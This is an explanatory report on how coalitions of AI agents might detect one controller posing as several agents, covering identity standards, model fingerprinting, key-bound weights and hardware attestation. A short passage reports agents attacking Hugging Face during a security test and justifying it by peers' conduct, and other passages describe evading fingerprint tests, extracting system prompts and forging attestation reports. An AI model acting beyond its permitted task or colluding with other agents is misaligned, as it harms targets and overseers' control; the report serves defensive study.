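As of early December 2026, none of the main standards for agent identity requires two agents to prove they have separate controllers. In April, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guidance documents and found none that covered the whole life of an agent's identity. They rated only WIMSE/SPIFFE, which gives running programs short-lived certificates, as ready for use.

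The standards were mostly written for other purposes, such as controlling access to data. One controller can therefore meet their requirements with two agents.

| Standard | What it can establish | How one controller could still appear as two |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | A user or organisation has given a program certain permissions | Authorise two agents from separate accounts |
| WIMSE/SPIFFE | Which running program is connected | Run two programs |
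| A2A | Nobody has altered an agent's signed description | Publish two descriptions |
| eIDAS 2.0 | The identity of a person with an EU digital wallet | Use the wallets of two employees |
| ERC-8004 | Which account owns a registry entry | Register from two accounts |

MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, does not cover identity. The US standards agency NIST has published a concept paper on agent identity, but Otsuka and colleagues found no instructions in it for building a system. Xia and colleagues counted 13 standards for the Ethereum blockchain written directly for AI or agents, of which only two had reached final status.

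The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, discussed agent identity at its recent meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan reports that the groups responsible for OAuth and WIMSE considered the difference between identifying software and identifying one running instance of it. Another session covered tracing what agents do on others' behalf. Flanagan argues that a service often doesn't need to know who gave an agent permission to act in order to check whether the agent has it.

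That is enough for a website that only has to decide whether to accept a request. A coalition also needs to know whether the same party authorized two agents. Pseudonyms like those Adler and colleagues propose could show this without revealing a name, but the coalition would have to add them to the existing standards itself.

Work on identifying organisations may help with coalitions of companies. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) reported in September that several identity organisations were building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval for their actions. One was GLEIF, which oversees a global system of identifiers for companies and other legal entities. Such an identifier can show which company an agent represents, but a coalition would also need reliable ownership records to find out whether two companies have the same owner.

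## Testing whether two agents run the same model

If no registry shows who controls two agents, a coalition can still question the agents. Researchers can recognise a language model by patterns in its answers, which they call its fingerprint. Most of their tests are for customers who suspect that a supplier is running a cheaper model than the one they pay for. A coalition could use the same tests to look for members that run on the same model and might therefore share a controller.

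Comparing members' contributions doesn't reveal duplicates when a controller gives each name different work. A fingerprint test can still link the names because the tester asks each one the same questions.

### Random numbers that aren't random

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

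Bruckner built a fingerprint from ten tasks of this kind, including coin flips, random letters and favourite colours. Each model did every task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, giving 40 combinations of task and language, called probe cells. The fingerprint records how often the model gives each answer in each cell. Answers are short, often a single token (a word or piece of a word), so collecting fingerprints from 165 models cost about $34.

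To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence in each cell and takes the average. Let $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ be the frequencies with which two models give answer $a$, and $M(a)$ the average of the two. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}.$$

The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the result is about 0.31.

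To verify a provider's claim about which model it serves, the tester first collects a reference fingerprint of that model from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service. The tester then puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint, the address where the provider offers the model, and accepts the claim if the distance between the two fingerprints is below a threshold.

Bruckner estimated the error rates by splitting each model's answers into two halves and comparing the halves. The median distance was 0.14 across 165 comparisons within the same model and 0.46 across 27,060 comparisons between different models. A stricter threshold wrongly rejects more same-model pairs but wrongly accepts fewer different-model pairs. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3%. This equal error rate rose to 10.6% with eight randomly chosen cells (about 120 questions)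 and to 23.3% with one cell.

Fingerprints are less reliable for finding related models. The model with the closest fingerprint belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Further training can hide a model's origin. For example, Nvidia trained one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's fingerprint was closer to those of Qwen models than to that of any Llama model.

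Two products with different names can also give closely matching answers. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from a Qwen model, about the usual distance between two halves of one model's answers. This doesn't prove that Writer built Palmyra X5 from Qwen, but a coalition that relied on product names would count the two as different models.

### Identifying a model from fewer answers

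Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Instead of measuring a distance, Parikh calculates which model was most likely to have given the answers. If model $m$ gave answer $a$ to question $c$ on $n$ of $N$ earlier occasions, and $V$ is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave, the estimated probability of that answer is

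$$\frac{n + 0.1}{N + 0.1V}.$$

Suppose $N = 8$ and $V = 20$. If one model answered "petrichor" six times and another never did, their probabilities for that answer are 0.61 and 0.01. A single "petrichor" then favours the first model by 61 to 1. Parikh multiplies these probabilities over all the questions and picks the model with the highest product.

On a common set of 66 questions, this method identified the right model from 40 answers 92% of the time, compared with 65% for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. One answer per question is too few to estimate how often a model gives each answer, but an unusual answer can still be strong evidence of which model gave it.

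In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) obtained many choices from a single request by asking for 294 integers between 1 and 355. They trained one neural network on summary statistics, such as how often each integer appears, and another on how each integer depends on those before it. The table shows how accuracy in the two studies rises with the amount of evidence.

| Evidence | Models to choose from | Correct model identified |
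|---|---|---|
| 10 one-word answers | 94 | 54.5% |
| 40 one-word answers | 94 | 92.5% |
| 96 one-word answers | 94 | 98.4% |
| First 32 integers of one sequence | 51 | 50.3% |
| One full sequence | 51 | 92.7% |
| Four full sequences | 51 | 97.1% |

With four sequences, all the remaining mistakes were between models from the same developer.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Bruckner's 7.3%, because Bruckner tests a claim about one model, while the later studies choose a model from a list. A coalition could identify each member's model separately and look for repeated names. If each identification is right 92.5% of the time and errors are independent, both members of a pair will get the right name about 86% of the time, so the coalition would miss up to 14% of the pairs that share a model. Both methods also assume that the right model is on the list. Parikh's method gives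 an unlisted model the name of its closest relative, so two agents on different unlisted models could appear to match.

Parikh's method worked on a live service. Across 13 open models, 92 of 96 endpoints matched the model they advertised. One endpoint that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4, and its billing records were consistent with how Gemma divides text into tokens.

### Comparing two agents directly

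A coalition that doesn't know which models to put on its list can use the test in *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which needs only the behaviour of two endpoints. The test gives a model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three email services, and records which one the model calls. Running 20 such tasks 50 times each takes 1,000 queries per endpoint.

The test adds up the squared differences between the two endpoints' tool frequencies. It then shuffles the records between the endpoints 1,000 times to see how large the total would be by chance. If the real total is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test classifies the models as different. Wang and colleagues compared all 630 pairs of 36 small open models, and the test distinguished every pair. When they compared each of these models with itself, the test never classified the two copies as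 different. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models.

A test of this kind can show that two agents behave differently, but finding no difference doesn't prove that they share a model. With five repetitions per task instead of 50, the test missed about a third of the different pairs. It also has a built-in 5% chance of wrongly separating two agents that are the same, so if 20 agents all ran one model under identical conditions, it could wrongly separate nine or ten of their 190 pairs.

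### Configurations and running copies

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) tries to recognise an "instance", defined as a model's exact weights together with a system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. Two running copies with the same configuration are therefore one instance, although a coalition that counts running agents would count two.

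One method is to ask the model for a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and measure how the sequence departs from true randomness. In a test on 237 configurations of 25 models, the method identified the right configuration 77% of the time with 32 requests. It rarely confused one model with another, and most mistakes were between configurations of the same model.

The first version of the paper reported 96% accuracy, a figure that Parikh still quotes. Outside researchers later reported that information about the correct answers had leaked into the test data. Without the leak, the original method scored 24.6% with eight requests. The improved method scores 60.1% with the same number.

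Unknown configurations are much harder to recognise. When the researchers left a tenth of the configurations off the reference list, the method flagged 41% of the missing ones, and 77% of its flags were wrong. A coalition of strangers would face this problem constantly, because each owner can write new instructions.

Even a perfect test of whether two agents run the same model could not count running copies. Two names would show the same answer frequencies whether they belonged to two copies with the same configuration or to a single copy. To distinguish these cases, a coalition would have to require work under both names at the same time, as in Douceur's tests.

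### When the same model looks different

An owner's instructions to an agent can change the agent's fingerprint. Wang and colleagues ran five models with and without an added system message. The weights stayed the same, so a test was wrong whenever it reported two different models. The table shows how many of the five models each test got wrong.

| Added system message | Test comparing characters of text | Test comparing how likely each token was | Test comparing tool choices |
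|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Error rate over all 15 trials | 67% | 53% | 7% |

Tool choices were more stable because a short instruction changes an agent's wording more easily than its choice of tool. But real agents often have instructions far longer than 50 tokens, and the one mistake in the last column came from the longest prompt. Parikh's method lost 6 to 9 percentage points of accuracy with the "helpful assistant" message and 9 to 16 with a short persona.

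Tools and reasoning can also affect the results of these tests. An agent that can run code could get its random numbers from a program, so Meng and colleagues told the models not to use tools. With reasoning turned off, the Kimi K2.5 endpoints that Parikh could score looked like the model's predecessor, Kimi K2. Training a model to reason also changes its tool choices. Wang and colleagues found that the choices of a reasoning version of a small Qwen3 model were about 14 times further from those of four other Qwen3 models than those four models' choices were from one another.

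The same model can behave differently depending on the provider, even if the agent's owner changes nothing. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers offering the same model. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. Parikh reports that the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could tell the two providers apart in 14 of 15 such pairs. If a controller rents the same model from two providers, a very sensitive test may therefore classify its agents as running different models.

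An endpoint can also change over time. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, fingerprinted endpoints every few hours, using 800 short requests each time. In November 2025, their system recorded a change at nearly every check of one provider's version of Kimi K2, while the developer's own endpoint stayed stable. In controlled tests, the system detected a new model version or less precise weights at the next check.

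Some variation comes from sharing a server with other customers, because the server processes requests in batches and a different batch size can slightly alter the calculations. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked models to rank candidate answers and sent the same requests again the next day. The rankings had an agreement score of 0.78, far below the 0.99 they had required in advance. In a later experiment, the score was about 0.80 whether they repeated the requests on the same day or another day. When they ran a model on their own server, heavy traffic increased disagreement 8.4-fold.

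These were rankings, not fingerprints. A fingerprint combines many answers, which averages out some of the noise but not a lasting difference between two providers. A coalition should test both agents during the same period and repeat the test on each agent separately to measure how much its own results vary.

### Twenty agents and 190 pairs

Twenty agents form $20 \times 19/2 = 190$ pairs. Suppose a coalition compares them all with a test that wrongly matches 7.3% of pairs with different models. Even if all 20 models are different, the test will report about 14 matches on average, since $190 \times 0.073 \approx 13.9$.

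If exactly one pair shares a model, the test has a 93% chance of finding it but will also flag about 14 other pairs, so only about one in 16 flagged pairs is a real match. The coalition would need an error rate of about 0.5% to expect no more than one false match among the 190 pairs. A stricter threshold could achieve this but would miss more real matches. The coalition could instead use a quick test to select pairs and then apply a longer test of another kind, such as the one based on tool choices. Repeating the first test would help less, because two different models with similar habits will probably match again.

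The 7.3% is only a rough guide for coalitions. Bruckner's procedure compares an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model it advertises, whereas a coalition would compare two unknown agents and might have no trusted copy of either model. Bruckner also gave every model the same instructions, but coalition members write their own, so the test would miss more shared models.

False matches could also be more common in a coalition. Bruckner's rate is an average over a catalogue of 165 models, many of them unrelated. Coalition members are more likely to use recent models from a few developers, which are harder to tell apart.

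### From a shared model to a shared controller

Unrelated owners often use the same model. If 20 owners each choose at random among five equally popular models, an average of 38 of the 190 pairs will use the same one. A coalition that treated every match as a duplicate would deny many honest members their shares.

Suppose a pair of agents has a 1% chance of sharing a controller before any test, and that agents run the same model 90% of the time if they share a controller and 20% of the time if they don't. If a perfect test finds a match, the probability of a shared controller rises to only 4.3%. If the test is wrong 7.3% of the time, whether or not the models match, the probability rises to 3.4%. A match can therefore justify asking two members who owns them, but not refusing to pay one of them.

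Two agents that run different models can still have the same controller. A controller that expects a fingerprint test can rent a different model for its second agent, so fingerprints are more useful for finding careless duplicates than deliberate ones.

Shared instructions may be a better clue to duplication than a shared model, because two strangers are less likely to write the same instructions than to choose the same model. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the owner of a system prompt can detect a copy from an agent's answers. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the answers on average. The test ranked a reworded copy above an unrelated prompt 87.6% of the time when both agents ran the same model, and 72.5% of the time when they ran different models.

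This test is easy to disrupt. On one set of short answers, adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced its success rate from 97.8% to 54.7%, barely better than chance. Two members can also match for an innocent reason, such as using the same public template, or because one stole the other's prompt. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which attackers extracted the prompts of commercial systems more than 80% of the time.

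### Why a shared model still matters

Agents with different owners can still run on the same model and all make the same mistake. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, so a coalition that wants independent judgements has a reason to care whether its members share a model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this effect. If $k$ voters make errors with an average correlation of $\phi$, they are worth about

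$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent voters. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters of similar ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

A coalition can't assume that different models make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to make the same mistake if they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so choosing the best available models may make the coalition's members less independent.

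The correlation between models' errors depends on the task. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 US stocks. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models worth 1.03 independent voters. This is an extreme case from a single market. The models nearly always recommended buying, so they were usually wrong together when a stock fell. A coalition can measure the correlation for its own work by giving members questions with known answers. This test is more useful than a fingerprint if the coalition needs independent judgements.

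Discussion can remove almost all of the independence between agents' answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered their answers separately. A coalition that wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore collect its members' answers before they talk to one another.

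According to *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), comparing agents can reveal how their biases differ, but not a bias they all share. This is true even when the agents answer separately, so the coalition needs judgements from outside the group to find a shared bias.

Agents can also misbehave together. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, describes how a group of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. Some justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a particular situation, other copies are likely to follow. The case doesn't show how much of the group's behavior came from sharing a model, because the agents also exchanged messages. Anderson recommends that an agent monitoring others should run on a different model, preferably from another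 family. A coalition that appoints one member to check the rest therefore has reason to find out which model each member runs, even if it knows they have different owners.

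## Tying an agent to its key, its weights and its hardware

Fingerprint tests give statistical evidence about which model an agent runs, but the agent's owner can distort it by changing the agent's instructions. Cryptography can give firmer evidence by tying the agent's identifier to its weights. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent that computes its weights from its own private key, and used a public ledger to check the weights at every step.

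### From a private key to a public record

The private key is a secret random number of 32 bytes. The owner computes a public key from it, which serves as the agent's identifier. Anyone can use the public key to check the agent's signature, but only somebody with the private key can sign. A standard function called HKDF then expands the private key $sk$ into the weights:

$$W = \mathrm{HKDF}(sk, \text{tag}),$$

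where the tag is a fixed label. The same key always gives the same weights, and nobody can predict them without it.

The network has only 416 weights. At each step it combines five input numbers, $x_t$, with a memory of sixteen numbers, $h_{t-1}$, to produce a new memory and five outputs:

$$h_t = \mathrm{hardtanh}(W_1 x_t + W_2 h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = W_3 h_t.$$

The hardtanh function cuts off values below −1 and above 1. The three matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ contain 80, 256 and 80 weights.

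The owner keeps the weights secret and publishes a short hash of them as a commitment. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash or find other weights that produce it. The hash alone doesn't show that the weights came from the private key, so the owner adds a zero-knowledge proof that the public key and the committed weights both come from the same private key, without revealing that key.

Suzuki used a public test network of the blockchain Solana as the ledger. A program on the ledger checks the proof and creates a record with the public key, the weight commitment, a step counter and a commitment to the agent's memory. It updates the record for a new step only if four conditions hold:

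- The agent's weights match the registered commitment.
- The agent started from the memory in the latest record.
- It calculated its new memory correctly.
- Somebody with the private key signed the step number and the hash of the new memory.

The agent sends a new zero-knowledge proof with every step, which keeps its weights and memory private. The signature keeps out anyone without the private key. The weight check also stops the agent's own operator, who has the key, from running a different network under the same name.

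### The long run and the substitution test

One agent took 166 steps over 2.36 days, about one every 20 minutes. The software that submitted the steps restarted twice, once after a network failure, and continued both times from the last state on the ledger. The ledger accepted the registration and all 166 steps.

In a separate test, Suzuki submitted a step with substituted weights, and the ledger rejected it because the weights' hash didn't match the registered one. The ledger also rejected steps signed with the wrong key and repeats of old steps. Suzuki wrote these attacks and held all the keys, so the tests show only that the program makes the checks it should. Protection against outsiders depends on the cryptography and on the correctness of the proof software and the blockchain.

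Suzuki then gave two agents with different keys the same inputs for 20 steps, and the distance between their memories averaged 0.68. When two computers used the same key, the distance was zero at every step. In a simulation of 500 pairs with different keys, the average distance ranged from 0.44 to 1.75, with a median of 0.93.

Random weights should produce different behaviour, and the simulation confirms that this network is complex enough to show the differences. But a controller with two keys then has two agents that behave differently. A coalition that compared their behaviour would conclude that they were distinct, even though one controller would collect both shares.

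### When two copies hold the same key

Suppose the controller instead copies one private key to a second computer. Both computers derive the same weights and public key. The table compares the results of trying to use the computers as two agents with the results of creating a second key.

| What the controller does | What the ledger does | What the coalition sees |
|---|---|---|
| Registers the same key again | Rejects the registration | One record |
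| Submits the next step from both copies at once | Accepts the first to arrive and rejects the other | One record |
| Lets the copies take turns | Accepts the steps in order | One record |
| Registers the key with another program or blockchain | Accepts the registration | Two records with the same public key |
| Creates a second key | Accepts the registration | Two records with different public keys |

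Suzuki tested simultaneous submission with two nearly identical transactions that both tried to move an agent from step 3 to step 4. One succeeded and the other failed because the record had already changed.

The same rule applies if the copies have different memories because they received different inputs. Once the ledger has recorded one copy's memory, the other copy cannot add a step unless it obtains that memory. The ledger therefore allows each key only one history, but it doesn't limit the number of running copies, which can all still work for the coalition and sign messages. If the coalition pays one share per record, the copies receive one share between them.

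A key registered with two programs can have two separate histories. A coalition can prevent this by accepting records from only one program or by comparing public keys.

### The price of another key

The design does not stop a controller from creating a second key. Suzuki's computer took about 48 seconds to produce the registration proof with one graphics card, so proofs for 100 agents would take it about 80 minutes. The owner also pays a transaction fee and a charge for storing the record.

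Each agent also needs a proof for every step, and each proof took about 39 seconds to produce. If each agent takes a step every 20 minutes, the interval used in the long run, one graphics card can support about 30 agents. A coalition could demand more frequent steps, but this would require more computation from honest members too.

Suzuki also tested a version that charges each agent 0.00001 SOL, Solana's currency, per step. An agent stops when its account falls to 0.01 SOL, and its owner can't withdraw the money. The currency has no value on the test network, so the experiment shows how to charge an agent for staying active, but not what charge would deter duplication.

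Suzuki suggests that a later version could derive a child agent's key from its parent's, which would let anyone verify that the two are related. This would help a controller who wants to disclose the relationship, but one who wants to hide it can generate an unrelated key, because proving that you know one private key doesn't reveal how many others you have.

### What a large language model would need

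The weights in Suzuki's network are random numbers, and the network is never trained. A language model gets its weights from training on data, and there is no practical way to find a key that HKDF would expand into those weights. Training Suzuki's network would change its weights, so they would no longer match the commitment. Operators can influence the network's behaviour only by generating many keys and choosing one whose random network behaves as they want. An extension lets the agent replace its weights from time to time, but the new weights also come from the key.

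An owner could instead commit to the hash of a trained model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes three ways to check that an agent used its declared model. The agent can run on secure hardware, the checker can repeat the calculation, or the agent can supply a zero-knowledge proof of the model's entire calculation. The coalition would then know which model each agent ran, but two agents that use the same commercial model would have the same hash, so the weights would no longer be unique to a key.

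The proofs would also take much longer to produce. Suzuki expects proving time to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of arithmetic, while the cost of checking a proof on the ledger stays the same. A model with 7 billion weights has about 17 million times as many as Suzuki's. If only one second of the 39-second proof grew in proportion, proving a single step would take about 195 days, and a language model performs a step for every token it writes. Proof systems designed for large networks are much faster, so this calculation shows only that Suzuki's method can't simply be scaled up.

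Suzuki suggests tying a language-model agent's key to the agent's history. The agent would sign a chain of commitments to its prompts and memories, and could keep its identity even if its owner changed the underlying model. A ledger could stop two copies from extending the same history in different directions, but one controller could still start two histories.

### What a secure chip signs

Suzuki kept the private key in ordinary storage on one computer, so anyone who copied the key could act as the agent. A secure chip can prevent copying by signing messages without releasing the key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a login system for AI agents based on such chips, though a full version has not yet been built.

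A key that cannot leave its chip is tied to one device, but a device can hold several keys. *Agent Authenticator* also notes that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. One running agent could therefore answer under two names, with the chip providing a valid signature for each.

A confidential virtual machine can provide more evidence. It is a separate software environment whose memory the processor encrypts to protect it from other software on the server. The processor also hashes the code that the machine loads and signs a report containing the hash. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the chipmaker AMD's version of this technology, stresses that the report identifies the code but does not show that the code is correct.

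These reports can help a coalition count running instances, which fingerprints can't do. The coalition can send a new random number to each agent's virtual machine and ask for a signed report that includes it. If two machines answer at the same time and each runs one copy of a model, there are two instances.

However, the coalition has to know what the code does. Many agents are small programs that send requests to a model on another company's servers. Two such programs, each in its own virtual machine, could forward their work to the same agent elsewhere. A single machine may also contain several agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a platform that puts multiple agents in one confidential machine and combines their hashes into a single identity. The number of reports can therefore differ from the number of agents.

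### Whether two agents run on different machines

AMD's processors can sign reports with a key specific to the chip. If two genuine reports come from different chips, the agents' virtual machines were running on different processors. As in Douceur's tests, the coalition has to request both reports at the same time.

Identifying the chip can compromise privacy, because services can recognise the same hardware when an agent visits them. *Agent Authenticator* reduces this risk by sending services only a general level of assurance, but the coalition then can't tell whether two agents share a chip. A trusted checker could compare the chips privately and tell the members only whether the chips match.

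The comparison still doesn't show who controls the agents. A cloud company can run virtual machines for two rival firms on the same processor, so a coalition that rejected agents for sharing a processor might exclude honest members. A single controller could also avoid detection by renting machines on separate processors from two cloud companies.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that hardware attestation makes copying an agent more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an owner can reproduce the same protected environment on other machines. They don't estimate the cost. Suppose a confidential machine rents for \$2 an hour and the coalition's work takes 24 hours. A second machine would then cost \$48, far less than the \$1,667 the owner would gain by adding a false name when three members share \$10,000 equally.

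If the second machine does useful work, the coalition may want to pay for the extra computing capacity, and hardware attestation could support a rule for doing so.

### Trusting the chip and its host

A coalition that relies on these reports has to trust the chip's manufacturer, cryptography and internal software. *AMD SEV-SNP* adds that the coalition must trust whoever physically holds the server not to tamper with it. In a cloud data centre, the company that owns the hardware usually also runs the software that manages the virtual machines. The technology is designed to protect against that software, but not against physical attacks by the company.

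A report from a member's own server is much weaker evidence than one from a rented server. A member who wants to enter a duplicate has a motive to falsify the report, and owning the server gives it physical access to the hardware. A cloud company has the same access but usually gains nothing from a customer's second share.

Researchers showed that the danger is practical in 2025, when they disclosed two attacks that extracted secrets from protected machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) discusses both attacks. Because they required physical access, it argues that guarded data centres are safer, and it proposes that organisations endorse the machines they host. Removing the underlying weakness would require changes to the processors.

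*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described using a small, cheap device to forge reports on Intel's version of the technology. This attack also requires physical access, so a coalition could reduce the risk by accepting only machines in data centres run by companies with no stake in the reward.

Physical security is not always enough, because some attacks use only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious host forge reports on AMD's system. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another, which extracted the secret behind the report-signing key on one generation of AMD server chips. A coalition should check which chips and software versions its members use, and may also have to trust the company that manages the server.

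A coalition can also check a genuine hardware report and still be wrong about which machine it is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a genuine machine's report. The researchers tested seven ways of linking the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

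Hardware reports still have some value despite these results, because forging one takes technical skill and the right access, and a small reward may not justify the effort. But a dishonest member can usually get a second genuine report by renting another machine, so better chip security would do little to prevent duplication.

### The ABCD framework

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes combining several kinds of evidence about an agent. Its ABCD framework has four layers:

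- **Algorithmic fingerprint.** A record of the model's version and design, with a hash of its weights.
- **Behavioural fingerprint.** Measurements over time, such as how quickly the agent responds and how often it refuses a request.
- **Cryptographic identity.** An identifier derived from the agent's public key.
- **Delegation.** Signed records of who owns the agent, what it may do and when its permission expires.

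The behavioural layer checks for signs that an owner has secretly changed the model. In the paper's example, a trading agent typically responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if a response time differs from 200 milliseconds by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers the alarm, but a substitute model that responded in 230 would pass.

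Suzuki's method can detect any change in the weights because it requires a proof at every step. The ABCD framework works with ordinary trained models and needs no secure hardware, but it detects a substitution only if the agent's measured behaviour changes enough. A slow network connection could also cause a false alarm.

The paper lists swarms of valid identities as a threat but reports no test against one. Its evidence consists of mathematical proofs and a worked example about a trading agent. One theorem is titled "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but it proves only that an attacker can't pose as a registered agent without that agent's private key. According to a remark after the proof, the theorem does not cover the creation of many new identities, which the cost of registration has to prevent.

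That defence conflicts with the paper's description of the attacker, who can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. Fees also did not prevent bulk registration under ERC-8004.

Suppose a controller registers three agents that run the same model. Each has its own key, declares its model correctly and behaves as expected, so all three pass the algorithmic, behavioural and cryptographic checks. Their matching weight hashes are not suspicious, because the framework allows unrelated agents to use the same model.

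The delegation layer could expose the controller if all three agents named the same owner. But the controller could register each agent under a different owner, because the framework allows pseudonyms and anyone can create another owner identifier by generating a new key. Requiring a personhood credential from every owner would make this harder, although a company could still register its agents in the names of different employees.
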